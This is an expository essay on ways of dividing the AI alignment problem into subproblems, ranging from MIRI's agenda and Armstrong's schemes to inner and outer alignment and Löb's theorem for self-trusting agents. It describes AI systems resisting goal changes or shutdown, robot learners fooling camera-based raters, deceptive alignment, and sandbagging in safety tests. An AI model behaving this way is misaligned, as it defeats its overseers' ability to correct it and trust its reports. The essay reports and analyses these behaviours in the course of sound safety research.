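# Dividing the AI risk problem into subproblems, partial solutions and remaining holes

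## The problem and the demand for a list of tasks

In writing on AI safety, the AI risk problem is the danger that people will build a very capable AI system that pursues goals they did not intend. This can happen even if the system is not hostile and works as designed, because the design may capture only part of what its makers wanted. Taylor and colleagues (2016), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, repeat the common worry that such a system would prefer to keep existing and to acquire physical and computational resources, because both help it succeed at its task. People who try to switch it off, or who need the same resources, would then be obstacles to that task.

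Some researchers respond by dividing the problem into parts and working on those. The terms "agent" and "utility function" need defining first. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* describes agents as systems that perceive and act in some environment. That description includes thermostats, so a slightly narrower provisional definition is more useful: an agent is a system whose behaviour is well explained as choosing actions to reach goals. What exactly this means is one of the open parts of the problem. A utility function is a rule that assigns each outcome a number. The agent tries to make the average of these numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability, as high as possible.

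### Painting the cars pink

In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher and one of the first people to write about the problem at length, uses a simple example to show how the problem divides into subproblems. He imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broad abilities at or above the human level) that its users can safely ask to paint all the cars on Earth pink. It should paint the cars and do nothing else.

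The example concerns a single task because a task looks easier to make safe than an open-ended mission. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a system that carries out such tasks a genie, and contrasts it with a sovereign, which makes long-term plans and acts on its own initiative. Users can answer a genie's questions before and during the job, and they do not have to spell out everything that humans value. The job also has an end, and a system that only has to finish it can be weaker than one that has to run the world.

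Even so, the obvious utility functions go wrong. If the makers set utility equal to the number of pink cars, the agent gains by turning everything it can reach into small pink cars. If they instead assign 1 to outcomes in which every car is pink and 0 to all others, expected utility equals the probability that every car is pink. The agent then always gains by raising that probability, from 0.99 to 0.999 and further, for instance by painting everything that might conceivably count as a car. Yudkowsky's unwanted outcomes include both of these, as well as cars painted white, because white looks pink under the right light and white paint is cheaper, and machines that keep copying themselves after the last car is done.

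He then sets out what a safe version needs:

1. It has to identify the goal. If someone holds a picture of a pink car in front of a webcam and says "do this", the system receives only a field of pixels. It might try to get more pink pixels from the webcam, or to make the programmer show it more pictures, or to make people photograph cars. And once it has the right concept, the rest of its machinery still has to work towards that concept.
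2. It has to do just that. It may not fill the universe with pink cars, or build a second AI that does. Telling it to change as little else as possible brings new trouble, since it might freeze everything within reach, or alter people's brains so that nobody notices the paint.
3. It has to harm nobody. It may not shoot people who stand between the painter and the car, run them over by accident, or use poisonous paint to save money.
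4. It has to stop on command, along with whatever it has set going. If it was in the middle of building nanomachines, they must switch off too.
5. It has to take no extra resources. It should not want to improve itself or to control more than the job requires, and it should ask before developing any new technology or taking in new resources that the job does require.

Yudkowsky calls this list preliminary. The parent page, Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, adds more problems, including how to build an AI that never learns what is in your basement, no matter what else it learns.

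Each requirement is the start of a subproblem, a part of the AI risk problem that someone can state and work on by itself. A subproblem's deliverable is the definition, algorithm, theorem or measurement that its solution must provide for the whole to work. For stopping on command, Yudkowsky offers a candidate definition in which a plan is abortable if the system can, at any time, convert it fairly quickly into a plan with low impact. This presupposes a safe measure of low impact, which belongs to the requirement of doing just the task, so one subproblem depends on the other. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* gives a larger deliverable with three parts. The system must be able to recognise outcomes in which it has done the task, using the examples, answers and instructions that users supply. It must be able to produce an acceptable plan for reaching one of those outcomes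 without bad side effects. Users must be able to verify, by asking further questions, that the plan is acceptable.

A partial solution meets a deliverable only under stated conditions or only in some cases. A hole is a known case, or an unproved assumption, in which a partial solution fails or may fail. In the comments under Yudkowsky's list, Paul Christiano, a researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center, gave a small real example he had heard from Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot learning. Her group demonstrated a behaviour to a robot (putting a block into a slot, as he recalled), trained it to recognise success, and then trained it to do whatever it would recognise as success. The robot held the block where it appeared to the cameras to be in the slot, though it was far away. The learned test of success was a partial solution to goal identification, and the hole was that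 a block could look in place from the cameras' point of view without being there. Christiano thought the group had fixed this by adding data on the positions of the robot's joints. He granted that one such case does not show the full difficulty. This hole was easy to find because a person in the room could see that the slot was empty.

Yudkowsky suggests three ways to work on a subproblem. The first is to look for examples of it, and for candidate solutions, in present-day machine learning. The second is to build a toy model and hope to observe something that experts did not predict. The third is to mathematically analyse an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, in a set-up precise enough for others to check the claims. He then names more technical subproblems, such as measuring impact and getting a system to settle for a job done well enough.

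Christiano doubted that such a list was the right place to begin. In comments on Arbital, the website that carried the list, he argued for handing nearly all of it to learning. People would reject plans with huge side effects, and the system would learn from the rejections to avoid them. Which parts are hard to learn would then be an empirical question. He also argued that treating a nebulous philosophical issue as a learning problem makes it precise, because the system has to earn reward in a defined environment. He added that hand-coding has a poor record against learning and that people in future will have better learning systems, so researchers should now work on whatever learning cannot handle. Yudkowsky mainly feared that nobody could test this disagreement until it was too late. A toy system may seem to have learned a concept perfectly because the test cases resemble the training cases,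 but its success is weak evidence of how a far more capable system would behave in new circumstances. He did not object to trying both approaches in parallel. If Christiano was right, one learner should pick up most of the five requirements from human judgement, and researchers would do better to split up the learning problem instead.

### Had anyone broken the problem into tasks?

People had been asking for such a list for years before the pink cars. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features that would make a mind benevolent, or "Friendly". The main approach of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI called itself until 2013, was to promote AI whose benevolent motives would stay stable while the system improved itself. In 2010 multifoliaterose, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, asked whether anyone had turned this aim into tasks.

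The question rested on a distinction between tasks and problems. Someone who has bread and peanut butter and knows how to combine them has a task, while someone without bread has a problem and will only be slowed down by treating it as a task. According to multifoliaterose, a problem will not be solved unless it is split into tasks, though the possibility of splitting it in principle does not guarantee a solution. In this case, multifoliaterose could at least dimly see a route to building an AGI of some kind, through approximations that needed less computation than a known mathematical ideal of prediction and decision. There seemed to be no comparable route to making an AGI Friendly, since it was unclear how even to start getting a hypothetical AGI to recognise humans as special when nobody knew what it would be made of. The institute listed a mathematical formalisation of Friendliness as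 a goal in its own research programme, but conceded that this was itself a difficult research question. To multifoliaterose, copying the brain of a trustworthy person into a computer seemed more promising.

A participant in the institute's Visiting Fellows programme, who did not claim to speak for the institute, replied that the fellows had lists of hundreds of problems and of fields that might bear on them, and had begun to combine these into a roadmap. They had published none of it, partly because they worried about public relations and partly because they had not decided what security precautions made sense. Another reader was incredulous that anyone would hide hundreds of subproblems that needed solving. The fellow answered that nobody yet knew which of the subproblems needed solving, or whether the lists phrased them correctly. The lists therefore did not yet amount to the division that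 the original question asked for.

A second reply was to start from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. The first stage is to find out what information specifies a decision problem and how an agent's make-up contains it. The second is to learn to extract that information from particular agents, especially humans, in order to define the human decision problem. The third is to design an efficient algorithm that keeps solving that problem. These stages at least have an order, and each builds on the one before. Multifoliaterose accepted that the first stage was workable but saw no tasks in the later ones. He added that almost any basic science might eventually help through some chain of events. For example, solid-state physics might make people richer and politics calmer, and calmer governments might take more care with AI.

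In the most memorable reply, a commenter argued by analogy that a problem that looks intractable may not stay so. In 1939, the commenter wrote, nobody knew whether it was possible to split an atom, let alone how to make a weapon of it, and six years later the weapon had killed hundreds of thousands of people. But Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found the evidence for fission in December 1938, and physicists in 1939 had a fair idea of what to measure next. Multifoliaterose asked about this, read the history, and found better support for the commenter's point. Ernest Rutherford had dismissed hopes of practical atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and Einstein and Niels Bohr had been nearly as doubtful. This persuaded multifoliaterose to put less weight on expert pessimism about a technology. Another reader pointed out that nobody knew how to teleport in 1939 either, and the analogy still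 has the difficulty that people remember the long shots that succeeded.

### Too vague to work on?

Outsiders with money to give were asking similar questions. In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked Jaan Tallinn, a software entrepreneur and supporter of the institute, whether it had produced any specific papers or tools likely to help make AI Friendly. In the transcript, which both men edited (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn answers that his knowledge of the research was limited, and that by far the most important contribution had been to point out the problem.

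Specific subproblems appeared in public that autumn. Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog), the institute's new executive director, repeated them in December in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011). When a reader asked what the institute would give the mathematician Terence Tao to do if he offered to work for free, Muehlhauser named five questions. How can an agent make optimal decisions when it can edit its own source code, including the part that decides? How can it keep the same utility function when its basic picture of the world changes? How can it have preferences about the external world rather than about a reward signal? How might one extend Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours simple hypotheses, to use richer logics and to account for observers seeing only what they are in a position to see? How can one approximate these ideals on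 a real computer?

Multifoliaterose found the list far too vague for even the best researchers to make progress on, and suspected that the institute's staff had too little experience of technical research to know how hard such general questions are. Further subdivision might help, Multifoliaterose added, but the institute did not seem to see how crucial it was. Muehlhauser agreed that a paragraph of English was unsatisfactory, but said that progress was possible. He pointed to recent papers on preferences about the external world by Daniel Dewey, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, and by Bill Hibbard. He also quoted the mathematician Richard Bellman's remark that stating a verbal problem precisely can itself be a major difficulty, and recalled that Claude Shannon had made the concept of information precise and Andrey Kolmogorov had done the same for complexity.

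The papers are the better evidence, though they cover only one of the five questions, roughly the webcam question from the pink cars example. Shannon and Kolmogorov show that people can sometimes make a fuzzy idea exact, but the 2010 complaint about remembered successes could be made against them. Muehlhauser acknowledged in the same exchange that Friendly AI might be an incoherent idea, and impossible.

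*Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (Muehlhauser, 2012) outlined a document that would state the open problems as formally as possible. Muehlhauser's earlier survey, *So You Want to Save the World*, had mapped broad categories of research question, but he said it did not explain the technical agenda, which newly persuaded people asked about first. Yudkowsky would spend a month writing up the problems as posts, and a team would then spend several months putting them into academic form. Muehlhauser estimated that the project would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000 for other researchers. He named five problems. Two were new versions of Solomonoff induction, one in second-order logic and one "non-Cartesian", for a predictor that is itself part of the world it predicts. Two concerned human values: how to derive a utility function from a psychologically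 realistic model of how people decide, and how to formalise what people would value if they knew and thought more. The last was an economic model of how fast a self-improving system would grow.

Much of the agenda, he added, should stay secret, for the same reasons one might withhold the DNA sequence of a synthetic supervirus. A reader called bryjnar had already pointed out in the 2011 exchange that the institute needed to show work to attract researchers and funds, and that secrecy looks much like a lack of rigour to outsiders. Secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking whether the published parts formed a coherent agenda.

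Readers of the proposal disputed the items on its list. One doubted that a listed problem was the right problem, and thought an existing decision theory already handled another well enough. A hostile commenter argued that a utility function defined over real-world quantities would be a step towards the catastrophe, because AI systems were safe as long as nobody could write one. The objection deserves attention, because a deliverable that lets an agent pursue a goal in the outside world works for bad goals as well as good ones. Muehlhauser himself had said that progress on an architecture able to use good goals would often be progress towards AGI that can take arbitrary goals, almost all of which would be bad for humanity.

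The document was slow to appear. In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later became head of the AI company Anthropic. In the transcript from MIRI (2014), Yudkowsky still says his next action is to describe "a bunch of open problems", perhaps on Facebook for a first draft. By then Karnofsky was asking whether work on these problems was likely to have a direct effect on how AI turns out, which was a harder question than whether a list existed.

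Yudkowsky answered that he had never had much hope of handing results to a careless project about to build an AGI. The deliverables were meant for a project that had worked with safety in mind from the start, because he knew of no technique that makes an arbitrary powerful system Friendly afterwards. Steinhardt saw this as a matter of degree, with more technical work on safety letting developers add it later in the process. Amodei asked whether a visual system built by ordinary statistical learning would already be unsafe as a component. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to include one if it learned in a well-understood way and made no policy decisions, but he was much more nervous about parts that choose how the system modifies itself. MIRI later published an agenda, and the excerpt in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* mentions a section on why these problems and why now,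 which is close to what Karnofsky had wanted to know.

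## Different ways to divide the problem

The five requirements for painting cars pink came from thinking through one task. Other researchers have tried to divide the AI risk problem as a whole. Their divisions differ in where they separate the parts and in how the parts relate to the whole.

A division of the problem is conjunctive if people have to solve every part to solve the whole, and disjunctive if solving any one part would be enough to remove the danger. Suppose a problem has four parts, and researchers have an even chance of solving each one, independently of the rest. Their chance of success is 1/16 if the division is conjunctive and 15/16 if it is disjunctive. Independence is a strong assumption, though, and it looks doubtful even in the simplest of the divisions.

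### A sentence with four words to deny

Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, spoke at MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* on 16 June 2016. In his abstract, he promised ideas for safe AI that do not require solving the problem of "friendliness". His slides, *AI safety: a box of tricks*, sum up the whole problem in one sentence, "AI is effective at unbounded unfriendly goals", with "probably" added in brackets. A designer could try to stop any of four words in this sentence from applying, and Armstrong describes four groups of methods and their flaws.

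| Word the methods probably deny | Methods | Flaws listed |
|---|---|---|
| effective | boxed oracle, interruptible AI, satisficing | allows danger; satisficing turns into maximising |
| unbounded | low impact, values about a virtual world | a question mark |
| unfriendly | moral learning, friendly utility function | someone must code all human moral concepts |
| goals | tool AI, goalless oracle | lying; the tool turns into a maximiser |

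An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and a box is a physical or digital barrier that cuts an AI off from the rest of the world. A satisficing agent accepts any outcome that is good enough. A low-impact system does its task while changing little else, and a tool AI computes things for a user without pursuing goals itself.

Armstrong does not say which methods go with which word, or which flaws go with which methods, so this pairing is a reconstruction. The bottom two rows are probably right. The top two could be the other way round. Satisficing limits how much an agent wants, which sounds more like a denial of "unbounded", and a low-impact system could be described as ineffective by design. The question mark goes with low impact mainly because the other flaws fit the other methods better.

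On this reading, solving one part of the problem is enough, because the sentence is false if any one of its four words is reliably false. The solution has to be a design that makes its word false and is still worth having. Armstrong heads one slide "Don't do much – but do some", and he describes the challenge for the virtual-world method as finding a world and a set of values that are both safe and useful.

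The flaws make the estimate less encouraging than 15/16. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, and building a maximiser may well be good enough. Someone who asks a tool for the best plan may presumably get the plan a maximiser would have chosen. So two of the four groups share a flaw, and whatever makes one fail might make the other fail too. Armstrong's last slide repeats the sentence with "possibly solvable" in the brackets.

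### Three human failings and one powerful machine

A year later Armstrong divided the problem by cause. In *AI safety: three human problems and one AI issue* (2017) he argues that most of what researchers are trying to fix is a fact about people:

- Humans do not know their own values, though they know them better in retrospect than in prediction.
- Humans are not idealised agents with stable values, and humanity as a whole is even less of one.
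- Humans are bad at predicting what an AI will do.
- AIs could become extremely powerful.

People are easy to manipulate, and their values are hard to define, because they are not clearly defined agents. Threats, tricks, seduction, exhaustion and drugs can make people act against what seem to be their own interests. If people were clearly defined agents, it would be easy to say what counts as a trick and rule it out. Instead, somebody has to decide how far a heroin injection, for example, is a valid way of changing what a person wants.

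Armstrong then sorts existing methods by the item they address. He puts inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's values from their behaviour, under the first item. He thinks its greatest weakness is the second item, presumably because behaviour is a poor guide to values that keep shifting. Corrigibility, meaning that a system accepts correction or shutdown and does not work against it, also goes under the first item. It makes use of people's better ability to recognise mistakes afterwards. Work on making AI systems transparent should improve predictions. Low impact and oracles are ways to keep AI from becoming powerful. Anyone who also restricts what an oracle may say has tacitly accepted that its answers could manipulate the reader.

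Armstrong writes that there would be no problem if people were agents, knew their values and could tell whether a given AI would follow them. If AIs were weak, people's failings in these three areas "wouldn't matter so much". So one can either repair all three failings or limit AIs' power, though his wording suggests that limiting their power would reduce the danger without removing it.

One reader of the post doubted that anyone could solve the problems of values and prediction, arguing that even AI researchers cannot predict such systems with certainty. If that is right, the only remaining option is to limit the machine. Armstrong expected the prediction item to need further division, because it currently covers everything people do not understand about how AIs would behave. It is hard to say what would count as solving such a broad subproblem.

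### What would still be hard if the problem were easy

*MIRI's Approach* explains that MIRI chooses which parts of the problem to work on by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler.

In the worked example, a programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter, an internet connection, some robotic factories and one simple goal, which is to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The program has to build a model of the world, predict what each plan would lead to, and pick the plan that would lead to the most diamond. With that much computing power, it can build the model by a known method. It treats every possible computer program, up to some size, as a hypothesis about what is producing its observations, throws out the hypotheses that do not fit, and gives more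 weight to the simpler ones.

However, each surviving hypothesis is a black box that only predicts observations. That is enough if the goal is a score that arrives among the observations and the machine cannot tamper with the score's source. If the goal is diamond, the machine also has to find which parts of the hypothesis represent carbon atoms, and keep finding them after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Nobody knew how to program this, even with unlimited computing power.

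MIRI defends this way of working by analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a machine could not play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could in principle play perfectly by searching the tree of possible moves, and practical programs came decades later. Someone with only Poe's understanding would not have been ready to write one. The analogy supports the claim that theory can usefully come first, but not that it has to. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, grant that application has often preceded theory, but argue that some insights should come before application when mistakes can kill people.

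Their agenda has three parts:

1. Highly reliable agent design should deliver an architecture that pursues whatever goals people give it, even in situations the programmers never imagined, along with a formal understanding of why it can be expected to. The open questions include how an agent should model a world that contains it, what makes one of its available actions the best, and how it should reason about agents smarter than itself.
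2. Error-tolerant design should deliver an agent that lets its programmers correct it even when it has the power to stop them. Soares and Fallenstein reject the simple remedy of penalising deception, because the agent would then have reason to look for deceptions that escape the technical definition. They want a way of reasoning that gives it no incentive to deceive.
3. Value specification should deliver a way for the agent to learn what its operators want. If someone trains it on many scenes of happy humans labelled "good", the simplest pattern in the data may be human-shaped things that look happy, and it might build animatronic figures. It therefore also needs to notice what its training examples leave open, and ask.

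This division is conjunctive, meaning all three parts are needed. Soares and Fallenstein say that a reliable and error-tolerant agent still does no good if it has the wrong goals. They include error tolerance because they consider mistakes in early systems inevitable, though it would arguably be unnecessary if the other two parts were perfect.

Solving all three would still not quite solve the whole problem. The agenda includes only problems that researchers can make progress on now, that few others are studying, that bear on safety in particular, and that it would be unwise to leave to a machine. For instance, Soares and Fallenstein call program verification (proving that software meets its specification) absolutely crucial, but leave it out because an active community already works on it. MIRI adds that a correct design is useless if nobody builds it, and that getting people to build it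 is a global coordination problem, which MIRI does not work on.

### Trying to help, or having the right objective

In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind define the whole problem as how to create an agent that behaves as a human wants. They describe two ways to divide it, which they attribute to Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah.

The intent-competence split divides the problem into first building an agent that tries to do what the human wants, and then making it good at doing so. This is attractive because an agent with the right intent can go wrong only by mistake, and its mistakes would probably do less damage than a capable agent working towards something else. People also seem to manage the first part, as when a new assistant sincerely tries to help long before she is good at the job. However, nobody knows how to define "trying" mathematically.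 Asking the system what it is trying to do does not settle the matter, because there may be no reason to trust its answer.

The define-optimise split divides the problem into first defining an objective that captures what people want, and then building a system that achieves it as well as possible, for instance through reinforcement learning (training by reward). Utility functions already provide the mathematics for this approach, but it is unclear what the objective should be, and strongly optimising a wrong one can end badly. Kenton and colleagues note that one might try to get the right intent this way, by learning and optimising an objective that amounts to "try to assist the human". If the learned objective is slightly wrong, the agent will do whatever the faulty version rewards.

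Under both splits, good behaviour requires both halves, but the splits differ in how much danger solving one half removes. If supporters of the intent-competence split are right, an agent with good intent and poor skills is mostly a nuisance. In the define-optimise split, the danger comes from optimising very well without a good definition.

Putting so much weight on intent makes it easy to treat problems of competence as less urgent. These may include helping people understand their own values and protecting them from manipulation by other AIs, since either may take a great deal of skill. Kenton and colleagues also treat the secondary objectives that an agent acquires in pursuit of its main one, such as tampering with the feedback it receives or disabling its off-switch, as a problem outside both splits.

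### Right in training, wrong afterwards

In machine learning, the problem can also be divided into what the makers reward and what the system learns from that reward. The specification problem is to make the training signal reward what people want. The generalisation problem is to make the system keep behaving the same way when circumstances differ from training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward had been correct, but it had not distinguished between getting the coin and reaching the end of the level, because the two always coincided in training.

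Outer and inner alignment divide the problem in much the same way, but in terms of objectives. A system is outer aligned if its training objective matches what its makers want, and inner aligned if the trained system pursues that objective. Kenton and colleagues describe inner alignment using the concept of a mesa-optimiser, a learned model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one used to train it. The worst case is deceptive alignment, in which the model acts as if it shared the training objective only because doing so helps it achieve its own. The generalisation problem is broader, since a system can learn the wrong habit without any inner search, as the CoinRun agent may have done.

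The outer half needs a training signal that stays correct even where people cannot easily judge the work. The inner half needs some assurance that the system will pursue the same objective in conditions it was not trained on. Here too, both halves must be solved, although some researchers doubt that they can be separated.

Solving both halves would still leave much of what people call AI risk. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, divide risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects such as mass unemployment. Specification failures and goals that generalise wrongly both belong to misalignment, as does most of what the other divisions cover. Nearly all of those divisions omit the risk of someone using an aligned system for a cyberattack. Grey and Segerie also warn that their three categories overlap and amplify one another, which they give as a reason that isolated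 safety measures are often not enough.

### One failure in every division

These divisions can place the fault behind the same failure in very different parts of the problem. In one real case, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having a human judge what the hand appeared to be doing. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it looked to the human as if it were grasping the ball.

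| Division | Logic | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's sentence | disjunctive | In "unfriendly": the hand's goal is a good rating |
| Armstrong's causes | conjunctive for the human failings, with limited power as the alternative | The makers used ratings as a stand-in for what they wanted, failed to predict the result, and relied on a rater whom the hand could fool |
| MIRI's agenda | conjunctive | Value specification: the ratings did not separate holding the ball from seeming to |
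| Intent and competence | conjunctive | Intent, if the hand aims at approval; competence, if it misjudges where the ball is |
| Define and optimise | conjunctive | The definition; the optimisation worked |
| Outer and inner alignment | conjunctive | Outer, if hovering earned good ratings in training; inner, if it began only afterwards |

In this case the ratings did reward hovering, so the fault was an outer one. If the rater had been able to see the ball from all sides during training, and the hand had begun to hover only later, in front of a single camera, the same picture would have been evidence of an inner fault. Telling the two faults apart requires knowing the history of the ratings.

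The intent-competence row is harder to settle. One possible test is to move the camera and see whether the hand follows. If it does, the hand is presumably aiming to look as if it is grasping. If it stays still, the result is less informative, because the hand may have learned a fixed position.

The divisions also suggest different repairs. A researcher who blames value specification would add a second camera or have the system ask about doubtful cases, while one who blames poor prediction would want better tests before relying on the hand. Armstrong's sentence is the least helpful here because it is about danger, and the hovering hand is useless rather than dangerous. The hand is neither very effective nor unbounded, so the sentence is already false of it. Limiting the hand's impact would leave it just as useless, since it already disturbs almost nothing.

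### Whether everyone is dividing the same problem

These divisions all presuppose some agreement about the whole. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, argue that there is no such agreement. Alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word has to say which thing should match which. They find three common answers:

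- Task reliability: the measurable behaviour of a system should match its developers' intentions.
- Social judiciousness: systems in actual use should meet some outside moral or social standard, and should not create or worsen undesirable trends in society.
- Takeover avoidance: a future, very capable AI should not be optimising for undesirable effects in the world.

The robot hand fails at task reliability but poses no threat on the other two counts. A recommender system that maximises clicks as its owner intended, and addicts its users, is reliable but not socially judicious. Whether that recommender counts as aligned in the sense used by Kenton and colleagues depends on whose wants it should be aligned with. They raise this question and mention the values of a whole society as one possible answer.

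Jha and colleagues go further and claim that work towards one of these ideals can harm another. Takeover avoidance means preventing harm from AI systems that are too competent, while much of the harm to society that worries people comes from incompetent ones. For example, researchers who worry about misinformation may want language models to make fewer false statements. Those who fear a takeover may object that a better informed model could be better at scheming against its overseers or deliberately underperforming in a safety test.

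Another conflict is between checking for good behaviour and checking for the absence of bad behaviour. It is much easier in practice to test whether a system performs a fixed task than to rule out every way it could go wrong, even though "it does only what we want" and "it does nothing we do not want" are logically equivalent. For instance, training a model to write unobjectionable reasoning may improve what its users see while teaching it to hide its intent.

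Jha and colleagues reply to the objection that the ideals mostly coincide in practice. They grant that some projects serve more than one ideal, such as filtering training data and having outsiders evaluate models. But an auditor told to check "alignment" might test whether a model can copy itself when the worry was demographic bias, or the reverse. They conclude that anyone who claims broad agreement between the ideals needs to argue for it.

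The case that the word covers several different problems is convincing, but the case for conflict is weaker. Jha and colleagues hold that if any intervention helps one ideal and harms another, no single ideal can unite them. This seems too quick, because a heavier beam may make a bridge stronger and more expensive, yet strength and cost are both part of the single aim of building a good bridge. Their examples show that conflicts are possible, but not how large or common they are. They list as an open research question how often interventions that reduce false statements measurably increase the capabilities a model would need for scheming.

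## Keeping goals stable and open to correction

In its agenda, MIRI asks for an agent that pursues whatever goals people give it and lets people correct it. Such an agent must keep its goals when it learns, rewrites its own code or builds a successor, yet let its operators change those goals. The first property is goal stability, and the second is part of corrigibility. They are hard to combine because an agent that guards its goals against accidents has much the same reason to guard them against its operators.

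### Why a maximiser protects its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gives the standard argument for why a capable agent would avoid changing its own goals. Such an agent can modify its own software, and it judges each modification as it judges any other action, by expected utility under its current utility function. A faster algorithm scores well because it improves every later decision, while a new goal scores badly because every later decision would then serve that goal instead of the current one.

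*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) predicts that a chess-playing robot would resist a change that made it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Suppose it expects to play 1,000 games of chess with its present goal and 500 with the new one. The robot would compare only those two numbers and ignore the value that its altered self would put on checkers.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives three exceptions. An agent might have a utility function that depends on its own contents, such as one equal to the length of time for which the stored function is zero. It might delete part of a very large utility function to save storage. Or it might add a desire to take revenge even when this harms it, and show this desire to its rivals, because a credible threat deters them. The 2013 paper adds agents under pressure, such as a very poor system that accepts payment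 for promoting a marketer's products. Omohundro considers the first kind of agent too obscure for anyone to want to build. The others all give up part of a goal because doing so serves the goal they already have.

It is less clear how many systems the argument covers. Omohundro thinks it covers almost all sufficiently powerful ones, because an agent that does not act as if it were maximising some utility function can be exploited. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles. A system that can inspect itself would want to remove such weaknesses even before anyone exploited them. But he grants that it would do so only if the repair did not take too many resources, and a system could presumably remain inconsistent for a long time if nobody was exploiting it. He describes the drives as "tendencies which will be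 present unless explicitly counteracted", which allows for a design that counteracts them.

In his view, forbidding self-modification would not be enough to keep an agent's goals stable. An agent forbidden to edit its own code might build a second agent to do the work, or write a new layer of software on top of the old one and edit that. So a theory of goal stability has to cover an agent's successors as well as its edits to itself.

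### Why an agent cannot simply trust its own proofs

An agent that wants its successor to share its goal must also be able to tell whether the successor will. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this problem for agents that act only on proofs. Such an agent uses a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. It takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe, meaning that it either achieves the goal or changes nothing that matters. One possible action is building a child agent that follows the same rule and uses the same T.

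The parent should not have to predict exactly what the child will do. If it could, the child would hardly be smarter than the parent, and there would be little point in building it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, call this the Vingean principle, and Soares and Fallenstein gave "Vingean reflection" its own heading in MIRI's agenda. The parent therefore has to reason about all the child's possible actions at once:

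1. It reads the child's code and proves that the child will take an action only if T contains a proof that the action is safe.
2. It assumes that if T proves an action safe, the action is safe.
3. It concludes that whatever the child does will be safe.

The parent can't take the second step, even though it relies on T for everything else. It would have to prove this step in T, and that is ruled out by Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. The theorem is that, for any statement φ, if T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T can prove φ. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can prove its own reliability about a statement only if it can already prove that statement.

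Let φ be "releasing the poison is safe". If T could prove the second step for this action, it would also prove that releasing the poison is safe, without using any fact about poison. If T could prove the step for every statement, it would prove that 1 equals 2. A consistent T can therefore take the step only for actions it can already prove safe individually, so the parent would again have to predict what the child will do.

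The proof of the theorem uses Kurt Gödel's methods to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". If T proves L, it also proves that it proves L, and from these two results it proves φ. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ". The theorem assumes that T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Together these give "if T proves L, then φ", which is equivalent to L, so T proves L. T then also proves that it proves L, and therefore proves φ.

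Very little of this depends on arithmetic. It requires that the consequences of T's theorems are also theorems, that whenever T proves a statement it also proves that the statement is provable in T, and that T proves it has this second property. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief share these features and become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are built on one of those logics. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the problem.

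Despite the theorem, a person who believes that T proves only true things can conclude that the child will behave safely. The parent cannot draw this conclusion, because it may act only on what it can prove in T.

One way out is to give the child a weaker system. A parent that uses T plus the axiom that T is consistent can prove more about T than T can prove about itself. But as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes, each generation then has to be weaker than the last. A parent with n extra axioms of this kind can have only n generations of descendants. Logicians can extend the list of axioms past infinity using infinite numbers called ordinals, but any descending sequence of ordinals still ends after finitely many steps. The descendants would also be able to prove less and less, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement.

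### Tiling agents and logical induction

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that approve building other agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found two constructions in which the child's system is no weaker than its parent's.

One approach uses an endless series of systems in which each trusts the next. Without a restriction, the series would be inconsistent, because a system could translate its own proofs into the next one and so trust itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore made each act of trust depend on a condition, for example that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. T can check this for any particular n, but it cannot prove it for all n. The series is consistent if set theory is, but its first system proves that the condition fails for some n, and therefore that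 set theory is inconsistent.

The other construction adds an unknown number k to the system. As long as k is above zero, the parent may accept what the child has proved, with k reduced by one. Mathematicians working outside the system can show that k may be as large as they like, so the agents can continue for any chosen number of steps. However, it is unclear what k would represent to an agent in the world, or why the agent should believe anything about it. Both constructions are partial solutions because they show that equally strong systems can trust each other, but they do so using systems that no sensible agent would use to form its beliefs.

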